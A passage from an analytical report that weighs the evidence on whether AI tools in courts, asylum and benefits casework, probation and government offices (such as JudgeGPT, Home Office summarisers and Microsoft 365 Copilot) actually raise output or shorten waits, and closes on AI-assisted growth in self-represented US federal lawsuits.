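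The Pakistani data could help separate the two explanations, because the court statistics also record pending cases in each district. If the gains depend on having work waiting, trained judges should have raised output most where there were many pending cases per judge. Mehmood and colleagues broke down some of their survey and usage results by judges' age, province, type of case and familiarity with AI, but didn't report this comparison. The comparison would be informative only if the exposure figures were corrected first, and even the less busy districts may have had plenty of cases waiting.

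It's also unclear whether JudgeGPT reduced the backlog, because the study estimated its effect on resolved cases, not on the number still waiting. The Decoder nevertheless titled its article *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Nationally, 2.168 million cases were pending on 30 June 2026, according to Malik's *Pakistan Top Court Eyes AI to Speed Up Justice* (2026). That is about 92,000 fewer than in 2024, when the trial courts resolved roughly that many cases a week. New cases replace most of those that judges resolve, and AI may lead to more new cases by making lawsuits easier to write.

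The Decoder also argues that the trial's gains are probably a minimum, because GPT-4 is much weaker than current models. A newer model would very likely help a judge more, but the original estimate may still not be a minimum if the trial's method exaggerated the gain.

Both court systems plan to do more with AI. Malik reports that Pakistan's judicial policy committee is asking experts for proposals. Ceará is preparing a statewide randomised trial that will combine MIDAS with a tool to help judges draft decisions. Pierri and colleagues expect the trial to measure processing times and help show whether faster clerks shorten the backlog or only leave more work for the judges.

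## What AI has done for asylum, benefits and probation casework

In casework, an official reads a file, checks it against the rules and decides what happens next. The simplest test of an AI tool is whether the same staff decide more cases each week. Most published figures for government casework are for minutes saved per case instead. This section describes one randomised trial of a language model, in which the tool saved almost no time.

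### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers interview claimants, producing transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, and search official policy notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports pilots of two tools for these tasks, one that summarises transcripts and a chatbot that finds and summarises country policy.

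| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates (2024)** | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| **Caseworkers with the tool** | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| **Caseworkers without it** | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool** | 334 | 270 |
| **Cases logged without it** | 95 | 214 |
| **Time saved per case** | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved on reviewing a transcript are a 32% reduction, so the task took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy searches, about 12 came before the interview and 25 when writing the decision.

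Caseworkers logged their own cases, so the estimated savings depend on how accurately they recorded their time. The Home Office chose the four units, two for each pilot, because they were available. It doesn't report assigning caseworkers to the tools at random, so those with a tool may have been faster anyway. In the policy search pilot, both groups handled a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases are less likely to explain the savings.

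Technical specialists also checked every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% because of mistakes or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The 23-minute saving therefore applies to summaries that had passed this check, and a fair calculation would subtract the specialists' time.

Even after this screening, 23% of users, probably six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, weren't fully confident in the summaries. While 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, and some caseworkers said they saved hardly any time as a result.

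The policy search tool inspired more confidence. Of the 39 respondents, 79% trusted its account of the policy notes, but only 54% planned to keep using it, compared with 65% for the summaries.

Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each pilot and upheld similar proportions of those made with and without the tool. The Home Office doesn't give the sample sizes, so the samples may have been too small to detect a modest change in quality.

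### From an hour saved to more decisions

The evaluation doesn't report decisions per week, but the case logs allow a rough check. In the summary pilot, caseworkers logged an average of 3.2 cases each per eight-week phase, whether or not they had the tool. In the policy search pilot, those with the tool averaged 5.4 and those without it averaged 7.1.

The logs show no sign of higher throughput, but I wouldn't conclude from them that the search tool slowed anyone down. Three cases in eight weeks is probably not a full workload, so the logs may reflect who remembered to fill them in.

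If a claim needs 15 hours of staff time, saving one hour would raise capacity by about 7% (15 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.07). Output would rise by as much only if caseworkers' time was what limited it.

*AI deployed to reduce asylum backlog*, a report by Chambers for the radio station LBC, says the two tools could save nearly 44 years of working time. The Home Office's director of asylum operations told LBC that 90,686 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of December and that the tools together would save about an hour per case.

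The multiplication is correct. Saving an hour on each of 90,686 cases would save 90,686 hours, or 43.6 years of work for someone who works 40 hours a week without holidays. At a more realistic 1,650 hours a year, it would be 55 years, the amount of work 55 people do in one year. If each case took 15 hours without the tools, the saved time would be enough to decide about 6,500 more claims, or 7% of those waiting.

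The sum also assumes that:

- Caseworkers use both tools on every waiting case.
- The two savings add up. Different units tested the two tools, so the pilots didn't measure them together.
- Every case still has all its stages ahead of it. For claimants who have already had their interview, the 12 minutes before the interview are no longer available to save.
- No summary needs to be withdrawn. If 9% were, the average saving from summaries would fall from 23 minutes to 21.
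- Caseworkers spend all the saved time on other claims.

Only the last of these concerns how an office uses its time, and a backlog makes it more plausible. Angela Eagle, then the asylum minister, also told LBC that faster decisions would save public money because the government supports claimants while they wait. That saving could be worth more than the caseworkers' time, but only if claimants wait less overall, and some of the wait may move to the appeal courts.

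### Checking the summaries after the rollout

Every asylum caseworker had access to the policy search tool by July 2025, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2026 by the Home Office minister Norris (2026), described the summary tool as still awaiting operational use and mentioned another assistant in development, for writing letters. Norris confirmed in a second answer the next month that the summary tool had gone live on 27 April.

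In October 2026, the digital rights group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation. The group criticises the Home Office for not telling claimants when AI summarises their case. It also reports that sample checks found higher error rates than the pilot, and that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

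Illingworth, citing Home Office documents that the group obtained, reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed. If officials picked the 203 at random, the failure rate across all summaries was probably between 16% and 28%. The department may have used a stricter standard than the specialists in the pilot, so the increase from 9% doesn't necessarily mean that the tool got worse.

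In the pilot, specialists intercepted the faulty summaries they found. If only 0.3% of summaries are checked, or about one in 330, the checks can still show roughly how often the tool makes mistakes, but nearly every faulty summary would reach a caseworker.

The argument about fairness is that claimants can't correct mistakes in a summary they never see. Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of their interview but not the summary. If the summary left out the date of an arrest, a caseworker might think the claimant's story was inconsistent. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test properly for differences between other groups.

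The Home Office replied that the summary is only an aid. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Experts continue to test the search tool, and staff can report mistakes to a dedicated inbox. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The department has promised to publish new evaluations.

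The two sides are partly talking about different checks. Norris described checks on interviews and decisions, while Open Rights Group complains that nobody systematically checks the summaries. A check on the decision could catch a serious mistake in a summary, but only if the reviewer also read the transcript.

The department's reply is also in some tension with its claim to save time. If caseworkers read the whole transcript anyway, a summary can save time only when they need to remind themselves of the case or find something in it. Some caseworkers in the pilot described using the summary as a refresher. But the saving would be larger if they read less of the transcript, so a manager who pushes for the full 23-minute saving may weaken the safeguard of reading it in full. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because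 people often don't notice such an influence.

A better test would be to give caseworkers old files with known mistakes in the summaries and count how many they catch. It should include caseworkers with long queues, since a busy reviewer has more reason to skip the transcript.

The independent inspector of borders and immigration may look into the tools next year. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information and had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

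### A randomised trial on unemployment claims in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger study design to test an assistant in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. The Stanford team worked with Colorado's labour department, which decides who gets unemployment insurance. Workers generally qualify if they earned enough and lost their job through no fault of their own. When the worker and the employer disagree about what happened, an adjudicator sends them both follow-up questions, and waiting for their replies can take weeks.

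Adjudicators found writing these questions tedious. Many kept their own spreadsheets of old questions, which they copied and adapted for each claim. So the Stanford team built an assistant with two parts. The first read the claim and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picked topics and could add instructions, and the second part then drafted the questions.

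Claimants' data couldn't leave the department's secure system, so the team used Llama 3 8B, a small open model that could run inside it. To teach it to draft questions, they trained it on 46,000 examples based on questionnaires by the department's most experienced adjudicators. Llama 3 8B is much weaker than the models now available.

Eight adjudicators then wrote questionnaires for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They alternated weeks with and without the assistant, in a randomly chosen order. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without. This design let the researchers compare different people on the same claim, and the same person with and without help. The adjudicators wrote 788 drafts in total.

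To judge quality, six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing who or what had written either. The pairs also included drafts by the AI alone and the questionnaires the department had sent at the time.

On average, adjudicators with the assistant finished a draft 4 seconds sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They asked slightly more questions, 4.3 instead of 3.8, and the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the assistant. In easy cases, the assistant quickly confirmed that there was little to ask. In complicated cases, editing the assistant's draft took as much time as the draft saved.

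But the assistant looked good by other measures. All eight adjudicators found it useful, although only half thought it saved them time. Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the department's original questionnaires in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%, with the rest tied. (There were only 90 comparisons, so this could be partly luck.)

Adjudicators working without AI also did better than the department's past work. Reviewers preferred their drafts in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%, so something about the trial other than the AI had improved everyone's questionnaires. An agency that had only compared the AI with its past work and asked staff what they thought would probably have made the mistake of buying it.

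Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons. The department may have sent unusually skilled adjudicators. The participants had no backlog and could see all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

The department had no backlog during the trial, so the trial didn't test whether the tool helps more in busy workplaces. Adjudicators had plenty of time and edited most of the AI's drafts, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions. Under pressure, adjudicators might have made fewer changes. That would have saved time, and the questions might still have been better than those the department used to send. One adjudicator expected the tool to be particularly useful "during times of a backlog", which is plausible.

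The assistant may also have helped some staff more than the average shows. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without it well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used it. This resembles the customer support study, in which the least skilled agents gained most, although two people aren't much evidence.

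The trial stopped at the questionnaire, so it couldn't measure whether the assistant led to better decisions about who got benefits. It also couldn't measure whether claimants would wait less time, the saving most likely to matter to them. If a better first set of questions avoided a second round, the claimant might get an answer weeks earlier, even if the adjudicator saved no time on the draft, but testing that would require live claims.

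### Ten minutes per meeting in probation

Probation officers supervise people serving sentences in the community and those released from prison. *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the service in England and Wales had 5,636 full-time equivalent probation officers in March 2025, 79% of its target. They and other staff supervised 241,540 people.

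Justice Transcribe records probation officers' meetings, transcribes them and drafts a summary for the file. The Ministry of Justice gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, after pilots in 2025. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published in October 2026, presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies. News coverage, such as Scottish Legal News' *England*, focused on an estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year.

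The figure for those hours is a modelled forecast by a team in the prison and probation service, "not a measure of observed time saved", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The ministry calculates the savings so far by counting the meetings and assuming each one saves about ten minutes. By late July, it had counted 1.2 million meetings, which gives 200,000 hours.

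The software logs each meeting, so the total is well established. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that it had passed 1.5 million by 14 September. Staff had summarised about 700,000 of those meetings since early June, a rate of almost 2.5 million a year. If each summary saves ten minutes, that rate would save roughly 410,000 hours a year, so usage is already close to what the forecast would require.

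The estimate of ten minutes saved per meeting is uncertain. In an early pilot, the Ministry of Justice reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time. If that is right, a ten-minute saving means that an officer used to spend about 13 minutes on the notes for each meeting. The true saving could be larger for a long, difficult meeting, and close to zero if the meeting is short or the officer has to correct the summary carefully. Timing a few hundred meetings with and without the tool would give a much better estimate.

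Even if the forecast is right, the tool would save each officer only around 45 minutes a week. The ministry has given it to more than 12,000 officers, so the forecast 450,000 hours a year would be about 38 hours each. The total equals the working time of about 270 full-time staff. In March 2025, the service was about 1,500 probation officers short of its target, so the tool could make up less than a fifth of the gap.

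How officers use the 45 minutes is harder to establish. Staff reported spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervise. Users gave the tool 4.7 stars out of 5 in more than 63,000 voluntary reviews. These are encouraging signs that officers like it, but the Colorado adjudicators liked their assistant too, so approval alone is weak evidence of higher productivity.

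Decisions per week would be a poor test for probation, because courts and prisons determine how many people an officer must supervise. The benefit would have to come from better supervision. An officer who isn't typing can pay more attention during a meeting, which could be valuable even if the tool saved no time. This might reduce missed appointments or reoffending. The ministry could have tested for both by comparing areas that got the tool earlier with those that got it later, but that is harder now that everyone has it.

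### Shorter waits for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs reports shorter waits rather than minutes saved. It says the average time to process a claim fell from 141 to 81 days. This 43% fall would matter to veterans, but it doesn't mean that staff or software did close to 43% more work.

In an invented example, an office receives and decides 1,000 claims a day and has 141,000 waiting, so a new claim takes 141 days. The office then raises its output by 10%, to 1,100 decisions a day, and the backlog shrinks by 100 a day. After about 17 months, 89,000 claims are waiting and a new claim takes 81 days.

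A modest gain in capacity can therefore greatly shorten waits if it lasts long enough. But overtime or new recruits could supply the extra 10% just as well as AI, and a 10% fall in new claims would have a similar effect. We also can't tell from the average wait whether any software involved was a language model or an ordinary program that collects medical records.

The change from 141 to 81 days is good evidence that veterans are waiting less, but very weak evidence about the cause. Crediting AI with the improvement would require knowing how many claims staff decided per hour worked, including overtime, and how hard those claims were. A comparison of offices that received the software at different times would be better still.

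### When an algorithm chose the cases in Peru

To reduce a backlog of cases against companies, Peru's environmental enforcement agency hired dozens of temporary analysts in 2023, just as it introduced an algorithm to share out the work. The agency ran a randomised trial, so Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, could separate the effects of the two changes, which a before-and-after comparison would have mixed up.

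The algorithm used each case's complexity, deadline and expected processing time to build a list of cases for each analyst, which evened out their workloads. It wasn't a language model and didn't help anyone read or write. Some analysts, picked at random, received these lists, while managers chose the cases for the others. The study followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

When managers assigned cases, analysts finished about 40% of them on time. When the algorithm assigned them, the share was about 5 percentage points lower, and the gap widened as the backlog grew. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. It also had no data on who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure, something managers partly knew from working with the analysts.

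The trial also tested showing suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly when managers had chosen the cases. Neither change affected fines or the results of appeals.

Peru's agency had a backlog, but its new tool still lowered output. A language model could read the case files, so it might estimate their complexity better than the 2023 algorithm did. It would still lack what managers knew about the analysts, so managers would need to write that down or keep the power to change the list.

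## Whether office assistants turn saved minutes into output

Much office work consists of answering emails, attending meetings and writing documents rather than working through a queue of cases. Microsoft sells an assistant called Microsoft 365 Copilot to speed up this work. It puts language models inside Outlook, Teams, Word and other programs, where it can summarise an email chain, write up a meeting or draft a briefing. Case systems record each extra claim a caseworker decides, but no system records what an official does with the time she saves on email.

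### Twenty-six minutes a day

From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 UK government organisations had Copilot. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Across 20,000 people, that would equal a year's work by almost 1,200 full-time staff.

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey question. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work, and the trial had no comparison group.

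The people who replied were also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical month. If that fifth saved nothing and the others saved as much as those who replied, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes.

Over 70% of users in the UK government's Copilot trial agreed that it cut the time they spent on searches and mundane tasks and left more time for strategic work. But the Government Digital Service says it couldn't identify how people spent the time they saved. Ministers told the UK Parliament (2025) that the trial had a "robust methodology", which overstates the strength of a survey without a comparison group.

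### The same minutes, a different question

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the trial and evaluated its own 1,000 licences. Its *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time savings were raising productivity. The two evaluations mostly agree on the minutes saved, so this finding does little to contradict the 26-minute figure.

The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without help. The department then adjusted the savings by counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if someone threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot.

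| Task | Uses recorded | Hours saved per use, before adjustment | Hours saved per use, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafting a document** | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **Transcribing or summarising a meeting** | 233 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Data analysis** | 47 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| **Brainstorming** | 81 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| **Writing an email** | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Making slides** | 78 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Generating images** | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

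The department didn't turn these figures into a daily average, but one can do so roughly by multiplying the adjusted saving for every task by its number of uses. That gives about 610 hours across 300 diaries, or 25 minutes per person per working day. Before the adjustments it would have been close to an hour. (Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those had volunteered for the pilot.)

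The evaluations differ because the Department for Business and Trade also looked for signs that people were getting more done. It interviewed 13 users and heard from six colleagues without Copilot, who hadn't noticed any improvement in the users' productivity. Some users spent the time they saved on policy work, while others went on training courses or took a walk at lunchtime. The department says that measuring productivity gains wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on them. Six colleagues could easily miss a gain of 5%, so their accounts are weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

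The adjustment for new tasks is also debatable. If an official uses Copilot to write up a meeting that would otherwise have had no notes, the department's method counts the time as a loss, even though the notes are extra output. Whether the time was really lost depends on whether anyone reads the notes, and the official's own diary can't show that.

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do set tasks, with two or three in each group. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 minutes for those without it, and their summaries were more accurate. But they took longer over a data analysis and did it worse. They made slides nearly eight minutes faster, but their average accuracy score was 1.5 out of 5, while everyone without Copilot scored 5. They wrote an email just 13 seconds faster, although staff who kept diaries estimated a saving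 of about 12 minutes per email. The groups were tiny and the test email was short, but a gap that wide suggests people are poor at estimating how long they would have taken without help.

### A comparison group doesn't fix self-reported time

In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions tried to improve on both evaluations by surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 with it. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences in jobs, backgrounds and interest in AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

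That figure is the average saving on each task, which makes it easy to misread. The eight estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searches, and they add up to about 155 minutes a day for someone who did all eight tasks. When the department asked users directly for their total saving, only 30% put it above an hour, so the two sets of answers can't both be right for most people.

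The estimate also depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. Without that adjustment, the saving per task was 10 to 12 minutes. The department argues that the adjustment is needed because AI enthusiasts tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway. But it measured enthusiasm after users had had Copilot for months, and the tool may have increased it. If so, the adjustment could bias the estimate in either direction.

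Copilot users were also about half a point more satisfied with their jobs on a seven-point scale. Staff may well value this, and it might help a department keep them, but job satisfaction isn't a measure of output. Only central office staff had access to Copilot in the trial, not frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres.

### Faster on documents, worse on data

An experiment can measure quality as well as time. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either a document task or a data task, and the researchers then randomly assigned some of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

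In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurer's annual report on its finances and risks. Those with AI took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the others, a saving of 34%. Graders who didn't know who had used AI gave the AI group's answers 2.21 points out of 4, compared with 1.89 for the others, a gain of 17%. The quality gain falls to about 12% after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and their scores on an earlier test.

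Part of that gain may reflect longer answers. Two questions invited a yes or no, and 35% and 25% of the people without AI gave little else. Graders gave such answers at most one point. Fewer than 5% of AI users answered so briefly, because the assistant usually supplied some detail. AI helped most when the answer was in one part of the report. Its users did worse on questions that required them to combine information from across the document.

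In the data task, staff answered questions about a large insurance dataset. Those with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% lower than the 36.5 scored by those using an ordinary spreadsheet. They also took about a minute longer, but that difference could be due to chance. Many of the people who chose this task were data professionals, so AI had little room to improve their scores, but that doesn't explain why it lowered them. Current models are much better at data analysis, so this result is probably out of date.

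The experiment is also less reliable because participants timed themselves and about a quarter dropped out. Many spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers, so experienced users might save more than 34%.

Even so, a 34% saving on such a task would raise the bank's output by far less. Suppose an analyst spends five hours of a 37-hour week finding answers in long reports. A 34% saving would free 1.7 hours, or 4.6% of her week. If she remembers to use the assistant only half the time, she saves 2.3%. The saved time won't raise output if her assessments then wait for a monthly committee, or if the bank doesn't need more of them.

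The experiment also left out parts of the analyst's ordinary work. The researchers had already chosen the questions and the document, but in her job she has to decide what to ask, persuade colleagues that an answer matters and agree with them on what to do about it.

### Less email, the same meetings

Dillon and colleagues used software logs to track what people did at work instead of relying on workers' memories. The May 2025 version of their paper covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Each firm randomly assigned Copilot to about half of its participants for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, supplied the logs, which showed when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote.

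| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| **Email outside working hours** | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| **Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email** | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| **Video meetings** | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Word** | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Many people used it less often, and 10% of those with a licence never tried it. The saving of 1.3 hours a week on email comes to about 15 minutes per working day. Copilot may also save time on other tasks, so the 26 minutes a day that British officials reported seems more plausible.

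Some of the fall may come from the way Dillon and colleagues measured email time. When a person opened messages less than 15 minutes apart, they counted all the time in between as email. Someone who opened a message every ten minutes all morning would therefore appear to spend the whole morning on email. If Copilot led people to deal with messages in fewer batches, recorded email time would fall by more than actual email time. People would still gain longer uninterrupted stretches, which are useful for difficult work.

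The logs don't show people turning that time into more documents. Among regular Word users, people with a licence completed about 0.79 documents a week, compared with 0.76 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report that people with Copilot created modestly more Word documents, so they may have started more drafts without finishing many more. Counting documents doesn't measure their quality, and the logs don't record phone calls, reading on paper or work in other companies' software.

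Meetings may not have changed because changing them takes coordination, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between people with more and fewer colleagues who had it, but even in the group with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. A proper test would give the assistant to whole teams chosen at random.

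Another possible explanation is that demand for meetings rises. Automatic notes make meetings more useful, and the companion paper suggests that teams may respond by moving more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings instead of spending less time in them. Meetings would then improve but take the same number of hours, and the logs would show no gain.

### No change in Danish pay or hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and looked for effects of chatbots by linking the answers to Denmark's official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including office clerks, accountants, teachers, lawyers and software developers.

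Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay and hours changed after the launch. They found no difference in these changes up to December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result also held for daily users and for the "super users" who reported saving over an hour a day.

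An earlier version from 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, put the average time saving at 3% and ruled out effects above 1%. The wider margin in the new version doesn't change the conclusion much.

These records are better evidence of who benefited than of output. If a worker produced 3% more and her employer passed on a tenth of that, her pay would rise by 0.3%, which is far too small to detect. The company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard stopped in 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms sold more. The records on hours are more informative, because the study should have detected a 3% saving if employers had turned it entirely into shorter paid hours. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also didn't cut staff or their wage bill compared with others, so most employers had not used the saved time to reduce spending on staff by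 the end of 2024. But payroll records wouldn't show a salaried worker leaving twenty minutes early.

RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research, reports that 98% of workers who used chatbots thought the tools had made no difference to their earnings either.

The one change was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or clerical work. Chatbots may help newcomers do jobs they couldn't have managed before, which would be an economic gain that counting minutes saved would miss. It may also be that people who have just changed jobs need a chatbot more.

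### Where saved time can go

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked chatbot users what they did with the time they saved, allowing more than one answer. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% did more of the task that had become faster, and under 10% took more breaks or leisure. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time used it for other work, and around 60% also used it to improve their work or to plan.

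These answers seem to conflict with the Korean survey, from which Suh and Oh concluded that workers mostly took the gain as leisure. They inferred this because they found no link between time saved and output, but saved time can also go into work that nobody counts as output. The Danish workers were asked directly, and they may not have wanted to admit to resting.

| Where the time goes | How to detect it | Evidence so far |
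|---|---|---|
| **More output** | Count finished work | No clear rise in completed documents at 66 firms |
| **Better work** | Ask graders to score it without knowing who used AI | Better answers on documents and worse ones on data at the Irish central bank |
| **Checking the AI** | Time the whole task, including corrections | Some British users said that checking cancelled out the saving |
| **Other tasks** | Ask workers, then find out what those tasks achieved | 85% of Danish users and 89% of time-savers at the British department |
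| **Shorter days** | Payroll hours and evening email | No change in Danish paid hours, but 18 minutes less evening email a week at the 66 firms |
| **Rest** | Ask anonymously | Under 10% of Danish users |

"Other tasks" is the most common answer and the hardest to value. One official at the Department for Work and Pensions said they used the time for important but non-urgent projects that they would not otherwise have got to. That is extra output, even if no statistic records it. Another person might spend the same half hour on a task they would otherwise have finished that evening, which gives them more free time but leaves their output unchanged. Neither survey separates these cases.

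Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In Danish workplaces that actively supported chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Across all workplaces, 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. The work of fitting them in should shrink once the tools are in place. Checking will probably last longer, although more reliable models should need less of it.

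In an Australian government trial of Copilot, *Evaluation findings* reports that around 65% of managers saw their team's productivity rise, while around 40% of participants could move time to more valuable work. But the managers knew who had the tool and may have expected an improvement. A department could learn more by choosing a few measures before it hands out licences, such as how many days it takes to finish a briefing after a minister requests it, how often senior staff send drafts back, and how much overtime the team works.

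### Does it matter who owns the office?

Private offices have the same trouble turning saved minutes into measurable output. The 66 firms in the Copilot trial were large companies that had volunteered to be early users, and their staff still didn't clearly complete more documents. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect on sales per employee. A private consultancy that finishes a report early can sell another, but only if a client wants one.

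The kind of work seems to matter more than whether the employer is public or private. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot most useful in human resources, communications and commercial roles, and less useful in legal and policy work, where exact wording matters. A lawyer in a private firm would have much the same complaint. In Denmark, software developers and marketing staff reported the largest time savings, and teachers reported smaller ones. Teachers' pay follows collective agreements, so working faster wouldn't be expected to raise it, but pay didn't change for developers and marketers either, even though they can negotiate individually.

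How much workers use these tools also depends on their employer. In the Copilot trial, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm explained more than five times as much of the variation in use as their industry did. Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training were four times as likely to use them daily as workers whose employers did none of these. Private firms were only about four percentage points more likely than other employers to encourage chatbots.

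None of these studies compares people doing the same job for public and private employers. The Danish data might allow this comparison, since clerks, accountants and IT support staff work for both. It would still need a better measure of output than pay, such as how quickly IT support staff solve the problems colleagues report.

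## Whether AI adds to the queue or moves it elsewhere

A court or benefits office can use AI to decide more cases and still keep people waiting just as long. Applicants and litigants have language models too, so they may file more cases and put more text in each. A case finished in one office also often joins a queue in the next. Researchers who studied MIDAS in Brazil suggested, for example, that faster clerks might only leave more work for judges.

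### Ten per cent faster and further behind

Suppose an office receives 100 cases a day and can decide 100. An AI assistant raises its capacity to 110, but applicants also use AI, and arrivals rise to 115. The backlog now grows by 5 cases a day, so after 200 days another 1,000 cases are waiting.

The staff are 10% more productive, and without the assistant the backlog would grow by 15 cases a day. A study of output per hour would correctly show an improvement, but applicants would notice only that the wait was getting longer.

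Longer submissions make the problem worse. If AI-written applications take 5% more staff time each, capacity falls from 110 to about 105 cases a day, and the backlog grows by about 10 a day.

Arrivals may also rise just because the office has become faster. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* notes that long delays can discourage people from pursuing an appeal. Some would presumably pursue one if the wait were shorter.

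### More Americans suing without a lawyer

The best evidence of extra arrivals comes from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people represented themselves in roughly 11% of cases. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the share was 16.8%. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers stayed roughly flat.

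Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there are no courts without AI to compare with. Shah and Levy instead checked whether the rise had the features one would expect if AI had caused it:

- **Timing.** The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% and 16.8% as chatbots improved and spread.
- **Who was filing.** Self-represented plaintiffs, who choose to sue, nearly doubled in number. Self-represented defendants, who have no such choice, became slightly fewer.
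- **Type of case.** The share rose sharply in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where people had often managed without a lawyer before. It barely moved in areas such as patents and product liability.
- **Place.** In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI, so a local change in the rules is an unlikely cause.

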